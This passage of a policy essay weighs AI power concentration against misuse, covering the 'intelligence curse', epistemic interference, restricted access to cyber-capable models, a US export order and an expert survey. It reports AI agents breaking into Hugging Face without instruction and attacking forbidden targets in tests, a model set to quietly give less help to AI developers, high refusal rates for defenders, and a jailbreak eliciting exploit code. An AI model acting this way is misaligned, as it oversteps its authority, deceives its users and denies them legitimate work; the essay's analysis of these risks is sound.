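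Autocracies with oil also vary a great deal. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, is wrong to list Oman with Venezuela and Saudi Arabia as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine use, think some rulers, including Oman's, built welfare states because they feared revolt. AI could remove that motive too, if surveillance and autonomous weapons made revolt hopeless.

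The last step of the intelligence curse argument is therefore its weakest, at least for established democracies. India and Colombia stayed democratic after their oil discoveries peaked, and Norway stayed democratic after it found oil. But all three still got most of their revenue from other sources, so they are only a rough guide to a country that gets almost all of its revenue from AI.

### Competition, taxes and jobs

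Competition could break the chain earlier by passing the gains from AI to consumers. If several companies sell equally good AI, none of them can charge much more than it costs to run, and that cost has fallen very quickly. This is a good reason to doubt that a few AI companies will collect all the income, but a weaker reason to expect workers to keep theirs. The profits could go to the owners of chips, power stations and land instead, and people with no money couldn't buy even cheap goods.

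Governments could also redistribute the gains. In the invented country, workers' take-home pay fell from 42 to 21. The government could make up the difference and still have 42 left for everything else, compared with 26 before. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, adds that taxes may distort the behaviour of AI systems less than they distort the behaviour of people, who sometimes work less when taxed.

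So the country could afford it, but the difficulty is political. Hadshar expects some redistribution, but thinks people who live on handouts are less secure than people who can strike. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that a state depends on the citizens it taxes but has economic leverage over those it pays. *Position* therefore recommends that legislators tax AI use by the token, the small chunk of text that models process, while governments still have a reason to do so. That seems sensible if the theory is right, but a later government could repeal the tax.

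Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar, objected that current AI systems already seem quite capable but haven't changed very much. Hadshar agreed that she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration if AI stopped improving. Judging by revenue, governments also seem a long way from depending on AI companies. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $30 billion in early 2026, less than 1 per cent of the more than $5 trillion that the US federal government collects each year. Even inside Anthropic, which has a strong incentive to use its own models, people still supervised and approved the research tasks that Claude "led" in 2026.

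A healthy labour market is weak evidence that AI won't replace workers later. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it can do all of them. National averages could also hide losses in entry-level office jobs, which 80,000 Hours thinks AI may automate first. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, company taxes provided 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country. If they came to provide nearly as large a share as oil does in Norway or Saudi Arabia, that would be a much clearer warning than a rise in unemployment.

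### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from taxes to institutions in general. In their account, people keep economies, states and cultures roughly in line with human wishes partly through deliberate acts, such as voting or boycotting a company. People also have influence because no institution, not even a dictatorship, can function without them.

AI could weaken both kinds of influence. Competition pushes companies and states to replace people with AI, because those that refuse fall behind. Institutions then begin to work without human labour or judgment. A ministry might use AI to draft laws, interpret them and answer complaints, until neither voters nor ministers understood enough to object. Companies that profit from AI could also lobby for looser rules, which would lead to more AI use. People could eventually lose control of their institutions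 without anyone taking away their rights.

The same might happen to ideas. Harmful ideologies have always needed human followers, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out. AI systems could keep such ideologies in circulation without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later make other companies' models adopt the same personality. They acknowledge that the harm was slight.

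The weakest part of this chain is the assumption that failures in one institution will spread to the others rather than prompt them to correct it. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to influence both governments and public opinion. Governments and public opinion did eventually turn against smoking, so the example also shows institutions correcting one another slowly, and AI might leave less time for that. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Carvalho (2025) explores how AI could break democratic institutions but calls this a tail risk, meaning that it is unlikely and would be very bad.

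Voters also have legal power to intervene. *How to Count AIs* points out that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Qureshi added that retired and unemployed people can still vote today, and that taking away rights people had spent decades campaigning for would cause outrage.

Hadshar doesn't expect countries like the United States to abolish the vote. She imagines a future in which parties use biased AI systems to choose their candidates, the candidate who offers the best handouts wins, and a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. Voters accept this because they are getting richer. But they could still elect somebody who promised to break up the AI companies, so her scenario requires that they see no reason to.

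### Advice from interested parties

80,000 Hours uses the term "epistemic interference" for the erosion of people's ability to understand what is happening and act together in their own interests. For example, events could move so fast that people need AI systems to filter and explain the news. A few companies build those systems, and the advice slightly favours the companies, either because somebody trained it to or because nobody checked. Journalists, judges and voters who rely on the advice then fail to notice that a company has become too powerful, or can't agree on what to do about it.

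The profile illustrates this with a fictional merger between two AI companies, which would together control 60 per cent of the computing power behind American AI. When the president proposes to block it, economic models produced with one of the companies' AI predict that the economy will collapse. Citizens ask their personal AI advisers, most of which come from the same two companies. The advisers argue persuasively for the merger, and the president's proposal quietly fails.

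Power could concentrate even if nobody lies. A company with better models and more computing power than the public has might understand events sooner and could plan accordingly.

Qureshi doubted that people would be so trusting, since most ChatGPT users would expect it to be biased about OpenAI. Hadshar replied that people have learned to believe plenty of what they read on the internet, and that it may matter more where journalists and supreme courts get their information than what the general public thinks. She also conceded that AI could make fact-checking much cheaper and that "it could all pan out fine".

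The least plausible part is that the bias could change important decisions yet be too subtle for anyone to catch. Rival companies have good reason to expose one another, and a suspicious user can ask several models the same question. These checks are less useful when all the companies want the same thing, such as lower taxes on AI. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar writes that she found "surprisingly little analysis" of how epistemic interference could happen or how much it would matter. This concern currently rests on much less research than the analogy with oil does.

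### Power that nobody holds

Gradual disempowerment doesn't always concentrate power, since ordinary people can lose influence without any small group gaining it. Kulveit and colleagues think the debate has often focused on power passing to a few humans, and that it might pass to AI systems instead. Those systems could make too many decisions, too quickly, for anyone to oversee, and some might in effect own themselves. Even if each did what its operator asked, the economy as a whole could serve people less and less.

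People might live well but have less and less say in what the economy produces, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggled to afford necessities.

One way to tell disempowerment from concentration is to ask whether anybody could reverse the change. Suppose every shipping company lets AI set its routes, prices and investments because human managers are too slow. An owner who could order all the companies to stop has concentrated power. But if any owner who stopped would just lose customers to the others, none of them has concentrated power, however wealthy they are. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise separate how much influence humanity has from how people share it. They note that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules,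 so dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to disempowerment.

Competition stops one AI company from dominating, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it also forces every company to hand more decisions to AI. A country with fifty equally sized AI companies would have very low market concentration, and humans could still gradually lose control of it.

### Countries that import their AI

Countries that use frontier AI but don't produce it could be affected by all of this before the United States or China. If a call centre in Nairobi replaced its staff with an American model, Kenya would lose the income tax those workers paid, and much of the profit would go to the United States. The American government could tax that profit and share it among Americans. Hadshar points out that rich countries give very little of their wealth to poor ones today, and she fears that people in poor countries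 could starve even if rich states redistributed generously at home.

A government that runs its services on a foreign model has little say in how the developer trains it, and its parliament can't easily make the developer's executives answer questions. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* warns that models trained on Western data could impose the values of richer countries on poorer ones.

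Safeguards may also protect only people in the supplier's own country. The exception Anthropic demanded from the Department of War covered mass surveillance of Americans but not of anyone else. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, but Huawei denied it. If the report is right, a foreign supplier strengthened governments against their critics, although with ordinary surveillance technology rather than frontier AI.

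Low wages in importing countries make it less profitable to replace workers there, so mass unemployment might well reach rich countries first. But importing countries are more exposed to a loss of control, because they have less influence over the companies they depend on. Open-weight models reduce this dependence, but a government that used them would still depend on imported chips and on a foreign developer for the next model.

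## When safeguards against misuse narrow access

A government that depends on a foreign developer can lose access to a model overnight because of a danger it did not cause. Anthropic's customers worldwide lost its two newest models this way in June 2026, after an order from the US government. That same year, Anthropic decided for itself who could use the full hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-6 Astra. All three restrictions were meant to keep attackers out, but they also determined which companies and countries could use the same abilities to defend themselves or make money.

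### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), in a few weeks the model found thousands of flaws previously unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Automated tests had run a line of code in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, five million times without catching the flaw in it. The model also combined several weaknesses in the core of Linux to gain complete control of a machine. It did nearly all of this without human guidance, so an attacker might not have needed much skill to do the same with it.

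Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would be less careful with them. It set up Project Glasswing so that defenders could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. It named eleven partners, all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations. It also offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

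Anthropic chose the 40 recipients and described them as organisations that build or maintain critical software infrastructure. That must be true of thousands of organisations, and Anthropic did not explain how it picked these 40. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries and described them more specifically. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of the new members' code could be catastrophic, and for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic worked with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government before expanding, but it made the estimates and the choice itself.

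### What the head start achieved

By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that they found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds between April and July, and that Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software. More than 33,000 of the total are rated high or critical severity. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that the partners' count comes from a survey with only 33 reports, and that organisations sorted their findings differently. Anthropic thinks the true effect is at least five times larger. The numbers are self-reported and imprecise, but even a large error would leave thousands of serious flaws that somebody could have exploited.

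By early October developers had released over 9,300 patches, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. That is about 1,550 a month since April, and at that rate patching the 33,000 serious flaws alone would take about 21 months. This estimate is rough, because one patch may fix several flaws and the partners' reports are incomplete. But it fits Anthropic's view that the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them. In June the company expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, so the defenders' head start could end long before they have patched these flaws.

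### Who was left out

In the same June announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing, with about 200 members, had admitted at most one in a thousand of them. It also protected non-members, since a fix to Linux protects everyone who installs it. But it did much less for those that depend on custom software, such as a hospital with its own booking system or a small country with its own tax software, because no partner had a reason to examine their code.

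Open-source maintainers could apply for access to Mythos Preview, but Anthropic's announcements described no way for anyone else to apply or to appeal against being left out. Until May, partners also had to keep their findings within the programme. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic then let partners share findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public, which at least gave outsiders a chance to learn of flaws that affected them.

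Foreign governments and their agencies depended on Anthropic's decision too. The Financial Times reported in June that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). IDM's *Anthropic Expands AI Cyber Defence Program to ANZ* repeats the newspaper's list of 14 countries with organisations in the June group. The list includes Japan, France, Canada, Australia and India, but no country in Africa or Latin America. Anthropic would not confirm the list or name the organisations. It may have had a good reason, since attackers could use a list of members to choose whose logins to steal. But the secrecy also made it hard for an excluded government to argue that Anthropic had treated it unfairly.

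### From invitation to application

Anthropic has loosened the restriction in stages without lifting it. In June it released Fable 5, the more heavily safeguarded version of Mythos 5, to the public. In August it added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, and announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, as Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes. On 6 October it merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which takes applications. On 30 November, nearly eight months into the restriction, it opened the latest version, Mythos 5.2, to US public-sector security teams through a government cloud service, though they still had to pass verification, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

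Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules of the October programme, which has three tiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports how Claude Opus 5.5 performed on CyScenarioBench under each tier's safeguards. The benchmark tests whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage attacks, and Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten challenges.

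| Access | Who may apply | Target for a decision | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | No application needed | None | 0 of 50 |
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Two days | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team Access, for authorised attacks | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Two weeks, currently longer | 34 of 50 |
| Specialized Access, for testing systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users each | None | 67.6%, measured with no safeguards |

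Every test used the same weights, and Anthropic's permission alone determined whether the model completed none of the attacks or about two-thirds of them.

Applicants now know much more about the criteria than they did in April. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, but to Anthropic rather than an independent body. Anthropic may also withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, so US officials would have a part in the decision if an Indian or French grid operator wanted this access for its staff to test their own grid.

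### The export-control order of 12 June

The US government had already shown how much power it had over access. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government ordered it to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even when it happens inside the United States.

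The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone, including Americans. Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous, and the order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital lost access. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check who their users are.

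The Trump administration said it acted on national security grounds. It feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models by phrasing requests in ways that got past the safeguards, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The concern followed a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

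Anthropic obeyed the directive but disagreed with it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the concern. It argued that the method was narrow and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier models. It also said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company did accept that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

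Anthropic's later tests support its side. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If so, the order took nothing from attackers that they couldn't get elsewhere. But these are the company's own tests of a decision that was costing it money. The government may also have worried about what else the method could unlock, though it never published evidence that would let outsiders judge.

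The order also hurt the defenders whom Glasswing was supposed to help, because they lost Mythos 5 along with everyone else. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore the model to a first group, which Bove describes as more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, Anthropic was still discussing access for the remaining domestic and foreign partners. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

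Before they ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' method more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company promised to give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, share information about jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It presented these as its own commitments, some continuing earlier work, so it isn't clear which the government required. According to Bove, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

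Anthropic had little time to contest the export-control order because its newest products were unavailable and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It restored access to them by negotiating, and no one has described a formal appeal. Its customers had no part in the negotiations. Ten days before the export-control order, President Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to new models. That scheme was voluntary, and the text ruled out a mandatory approval process, according to IDM. The export controls still had an effect close to mandatory approval, as did the White House's delay of GPT-5.6 later that month.

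### GPT-6 Astra

In August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, then unfinished, could write working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity, or devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets. It paused some work on the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September as its first model at "Critical", the highest cyber level in its *Preparedness Framework*. Members of Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, got it first, and paying customers were to follow within days, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* reports. The public could therefore soon use Astra, but not its full cyber capabilities.

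OpenAI chooses who gets Daybreak Blue, which is for defensive work such as malware analysis, and Daybreak Red, which is for authorised attacks and advanced research into flaws. OpenAI says it considers an applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. That last criterion leaves a lot to the reviewer's judgment. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Users can write to customer support if the model refuses a legitimate request, but OpenAI's guidance mentions no way to appeal a rejected application. *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* adds that members must accept continuous monitoring and, since September, use hardware security keys.

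In November, OpenAI extended early access to Astra through Daybreak Blue to more organisations and individual researchers, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026). It also began opening GPT-5.6-Cyber, an older specialist model, to all Red customers. On the same day, it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find security flaws, to selected Red customers, with the rest due to receive access in the following weeks.

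Under OpenAI's current rules, Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier general-purpose model. It does so on Astra only for organisations that also have Red approval, and on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra even those organisations must use Red. Individuals can't apply for Red, though OpenAI has made a few exceptions. Nearly three months after Astra's release, most users still can't get its full capabilities, and OpenAI has set no date for changing this.

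Vetting customers also does little about a danger that comes from the model itself. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July without any customer telling them to. After that incident, OpenAI built a test that gives GPT-6 Cyber a hard task surrounded by easy targets it has no permission to attack. Riley reports that the model attacked a forbidden target in 0.07 per cent of runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and in no runs once OpenAI added safety instructions. If those results hold up in real use, training models to respect such limits would reduce the danger without excluding anybody.

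### Why gates favour the people inside

A request to find a flaw in a program looks much the same whether the person wants to fix it or exploit it. Anthropic blocks ambiguous requests, along with some that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from frontier models as a result. Since the developer can't reliably tell which requests are harmful, it chooses which people to approve, and they get a better tool for every use of the ability.

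Part of the advantage of having access is commercial. Booz Allen, a large American contractor and Glasswing member, had one analyst use Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in twelve days. The company told Anthropic that the work would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. If that team were four people working for 60 days, a competitor without access would need 20 times as much labour. The team's size is a guess, and Booz Allen had an interest in praising a tool it uses to win business, but even a much smaller advantage would matter in a bid for a contract.

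OpenAI goes further by letting approved partners build its restricted models into the products and services they sell, according to its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. The partners include Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which were also founding members of Glasswing. Their customers can benefit from the models' protection without having direct access to them, but they depend on the partner for it.

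Application rules can favour established companies even if nobody intends it. To get Red Team Access from Anthropic, a security testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or membership, or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. Without any of these, it needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. These precautions are sensible because a criminal can easily register a company, but they would also shut out an honest start-up in its first year unless it already had one of the recognised credentials.

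Companies with access may also influence the rules. After the June order, Anthropic began drafting a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It hopes the scale will become a basis for industry-wide rules. If it does, small developers will have to follow a standard that some of their largest competitors helped write, though Anthropic has invited others to join.

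Countries can gain an advantage in the same way. Brad Medairy, who runs Booz Allen's national cybersecurity business, called the discovery of flaws "a clear U.S. advantage" and "an important differentiator to maintain". Anthropic wrote in its April announcement that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. For them, access restrictions that keep out hostile states also preserve that lead. A neutral country may reasonably see the same restrictions as a way to keep it dependent.

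The rules and the choice of who got access first therefore give good support to the criticism that gates favour incumbents. There is less evidence that gates have harmed competition, because none of these programmes has published figures on rejected applicants or on the business that excluded firms lost. Anthropic also expects many companies that do defensive security work to qualify for Defense Access, and its grants help open-source projects that could never pay for this kind of review.

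### The case for restricting access anyway

The best argument for Glasswing is that open release would probably have been worse. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April, attackers and defenders would have got them on the same day. Defenders have to write, test and install fixes for every flaw, while an attacker needs only one that is still unpatched. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* uses similar reasoning to propose equipping trusted defenders before attackers use AI at scale. Nobody can test what an open release would have done, but the slow pace of patching strengthens the argument. Slow patching is also a reason to give many more defenders access, since they can't start to fix a flaw they don't know about.

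Restrictions are also easier to reverse than releases. Anthropic expanded access from about 50 organisations to about 200 and then to open applications, but it could not have recalled published weights. The June order showed that Anthropic could also take Fable 5 away from hundreds of millions of people in an evening. A government worried about a dangerous model will value that power, but a hospital or foreign ministry that relies on the model has good reason to fear it.

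Such restrictions are only partly temporary. The export order ended in under three weeks, and old models become easier to get. But OpenAI and Anthropic apply the restriction again to each stronger model, and Google also gave Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first. An individual researcher may eventually get this year's best tool, but by then approved companies will have a better one. If attackers keep improving too, there may never be a good time to stop restricting access.

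Anthropic says it wants to make Mythos-level abilities generally available once it has strong and precise enough safeguards, which no developer had in June. The restriction has no end date, and Anthropic will judge when its safeguards are good enough. In June, Anthropic also decided that its most capable model should quietly give less help to people developing AI, which gives outsiders some reason to want someone else to make that judgment.

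### Who should decide?

Anthropic and OpenAI appointed themselves to decide who could have these abilities. In April this was hard to avoid, because Anthropic had the model, and releasing it to everyone or withholding it from everyone would also have been a decision. Anthropic seems to have recognised the problem, since its first announcement suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually take over large security projects of this kind.

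The lack of agreed criteria is much harder to excuse. "Critical" software could mean software that many Americans use, software that would cause the most deaths if it failed, or software that a poor country couldn't replace. Each definition would produce a different list of members. Anthropic estimated how many people an attack would affect, which is a reasonable measure, but it favours large suppliers over small countries. An attack could disable every public service in a country of five million people and still affect far fewer than the 100 million people that Anthropic gave as typical for its June members.

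The export order shows that replacing a company with a government doesn't solve this. Of the three restrictions, the government's order had the least public explanation and the crudest criterion, and it cut off the most people, even though an elected government has a much better claim to decide national security matters than a company's executives do. Foreign users could not vote for that government, and the American users who lost access had no hearing. By November both companies had published at least some of their criteria and told people how to apply, which the government never did for its order.

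Company reviewers and government officials may both tend to admit too few people, even with good intentions, because they seldom see the harm caused by turning someone away. If they admit an attacker, the damage may be public and traceable to them. If they turn away a small hospital and criminals later break into it through a flaw the model would have found, hardly anyone will connect the two events. Neither company has published how many defenders it has turned away or what happened to them afterwards.

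## How the two risks compare in likelihood, harm and reversibility

Deciding how many organisations may use a dangerous model means trading the risk of misuse against the risk of concentrated power, usually without an estimate of either. Several people have estimated that the two risks are similar for the rest of this decade, but their estimates rest on judgement because no frontier model has yet caused a large-scale disaster of either kind.

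### What 272 experts thought

The most direct comparison comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study of 272 experts released in June 2026. The experts took part in up to three survey rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. Before the later rounds, the researchers showed them everyone's answers and reasons so that they could revise their own answers.

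The survey covered 24 risks over five years. For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm as grave as "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". Experts did this once assuming that companies and governments would take no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they would make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts.

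| | Power centralization | Weapons and cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Average severity, no new measures | 3.47 | 3.49 |
| Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | 18% (12–25%) | 21% (15–28%) |
| Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic measures | 11% | 12% |
| Experts who put it among their three greatest concerns | 23.5% | 26.8% |

The panel saw almost no difference between the two risks. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals, and they overlap heavily. These intervals show how far the average might move with a different sample of similar experts, but not whether such experts predict well.

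On average, the experts thought pragmatic measures would cut the chance of catastrophe by about two-fifths for both power centralization and misuse. These averages don't support one participant's view that power centralization is "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", which rested on the fact that the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. But the researchers deliberately kept their description of the measures short, so the experts may have had different ones in mind, such as an antitrust law or a better filter for dangerous requests.

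The panel was partly self-selected. People could nominate themselves through a public form, and those who worry about AI were probably more likely to do so. About four-fifths of its members came from Europe or North America. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. The groups that rated power centralization and weapons therefore differed somewhat, and each may have been unusually worried about its own subject. The question about greatest concerns avoids this problem because everyone chose from all 24 risks. In that question, weapons ranked first and power centralization second.

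Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) do. Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. These estimates suggest caution about the panel's absolute numbers, although the two aren't directly comparable because at least one tournament counted an event as a catastrophe only if it caused at least 800 million deaths. The panel's comparison between the two risks may be more reliable, if specialists exaggerate both by a similar amount.

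The survey's broad, overlapping categories are a more serious problem for the comparison. The power category also covered inequality, even though the survey had a separate category for inequality and unemployment. "Weapons and cyberattacks" was just as broad, covering governments' autonomous weapons programmes as well as lone attackers with ordinary AI tools. An expert who feared a government with an army of robots could have recorded that fear under either power or weapons.

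The severity scale also equates harms that few people would consider equal. A cyberattack could cost $100 billion without killing anyone, and the affected countries might recover within a few years, yet the scale puts it in the same class as a dictatorship nobody could remove. The researchers acknowledge the problem and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. If so, two risks with similar probabilities of "catastrophe" could differ a hundredfold in potential harm.

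### The 23 per cent estimate

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, a LessWrong post (nonplus, 2026), gives a much longer-range estimate. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent, assuming that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives this century and that people solve the alignment problem.

The 23 per cent estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment succeeds. A reader who gives the first a 60 per cent chance, and the second a 50 per cent chance if the first happens, would put the chance of this outcome at 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.23, or about 7 per cent. That figure excludes concentration of power without superintelligence. It also excludes cases in which alignment fails, but people might then lose control to the AI itself, which would be no better.

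Heads of government account for more than half of the 23 per cent. The post rates two routes as most likely. A dictatorship could pull ahead of democratic countries in AI, or an elected leader could join forces with a leading AI company. Routes through the leader of an AI company add up to only about 8 per cent, which presumably excludes that alliance. The post gives these routes a lower figure because governments can watch companies gain power and can step in. The earlier comparison of AI-enabled coups by presidents and by company heads led to a similar conclusion.

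The post acknowledges that its ranges are wide and that its numbers combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a guess into smaller guesses can expose inconsistencies, but it doesn't add evidence. The split between presidents and company heads is more useful than the total because other people can examine the reason for it. The split would change, for example, if governments turned out to know very little about what AI companies do internally.

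The 23 per cent and the Delphi panel's 18 per cent measure very different things. An 18 per cent chance over five years is nearly 4 per cent a year. If that rate held until 2100, the chance of at least one catastrophe from power centralization would be about 95 per cent, so the panel was evidently counting many events far less extreme than 25 people controlling the future. Neither number can serve as a forecast of misuse over the whole century, which leaves no misuse estimate to compare with the 23 per cent.

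Which risk is greater may depend on the period considered. Dean Ball, giving his own views rather than OpenAI's, introduced the company's Strategic Futures team in *These Parchment Barriers*. The team's founding idea is that concentration of power is the largest and most serious category of risk in the long run. His reason is close to the intelligence curse argument, that rulers may stop needing people's cooperation. That would take time because armies and tax systems change slowly, whereas a model that can help somebody make a pathogen is dangerous as soon as that person has it. Somebody could therefore consistently think that misuse is the greater danger until 2030 and concentration the greater danger after that.

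### Three endings to the race

If the two risks are roughly equal, it is hard to decide how many developers there should be, because changing the number raises one risk and lowers the other. Altman raised this question with OpenAI's staff in October 2026, when he described three ways the race to build the most advanced AI might end. The technology publication The Information reported his remarks on 19 October, citing people familiar with the conversation, according to Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível" na evolução da inteligência*. Some later reports call the talk a memo.

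Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026) sets out the three endings:

- An international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, audits the most powerful systems before release and controls the world's use of computing power.
- The leading companies merge their laboratories into one organisation, modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. Altman called this the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.
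- One developer is first to build AI that can improve itself, and it becomes so powerful that it can cut every rival off from chips. Altman called this the "Eliezer plan".

Sam Altman reportedly favoured the international body. In the scenario where one company dominates, the winner could "melt everyone else's GPUs", according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. Altman said of that scenario, "Obviously I think that one's terrible". OpenAI planned to decide within a year which ending to promote.

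The third name refers to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI might kill everyone. Antena 3 reports that he gave burning all GPUs as an example of what responsible developers might need to be able to do to stop more dangerous developers. Altman's worst case of concentrated power is therefore based on an idea about safety. A developer that believed its rivals were about to cause a disaster could shut them down with good intentions and still end up with nobody able to overrule it.

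### Would fewer developers be safer?

The first argument for having fewer developers is that they would have less reason to race. Suppose two companies would both prefer to spend six months testing their next models. If one releases early, it takes the other's customers, so each does better by releasing early whatever the other does, and neither model gets proper testing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu uses in *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?* to explain why companies acting alone may produce the worst outcome for everyone. Altman seems to feel this pressure, since he reportedly told the same staff that OpenAI couldn't risk losing ground to its competitors. A merged laboratory would not face this pressure from domestic competitors.

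Fewer developers could also mean fewer thefts of model weights. If five companies each had a 5 per cent chance of a theft in a given year, and the thefts were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 23 per cent. One company with the same security would have a 5 per cent chance. These numbers are invented, and the comparison understates the risk to a merged company, because hostile states would try much harder to steal from a company that held everybody's best methods. A merger would still make a theft less likely if the merged company's own chance stayed below 23 per cent.

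A single supplier could also enforce one set of safeguards. With five suppliers, a criminal refused by four can go to the fifth, so the public's protection depends largely on the most careless company. A refusal or closed account would be much harder to get around if there were only one supplier and no comparable open-weight model.

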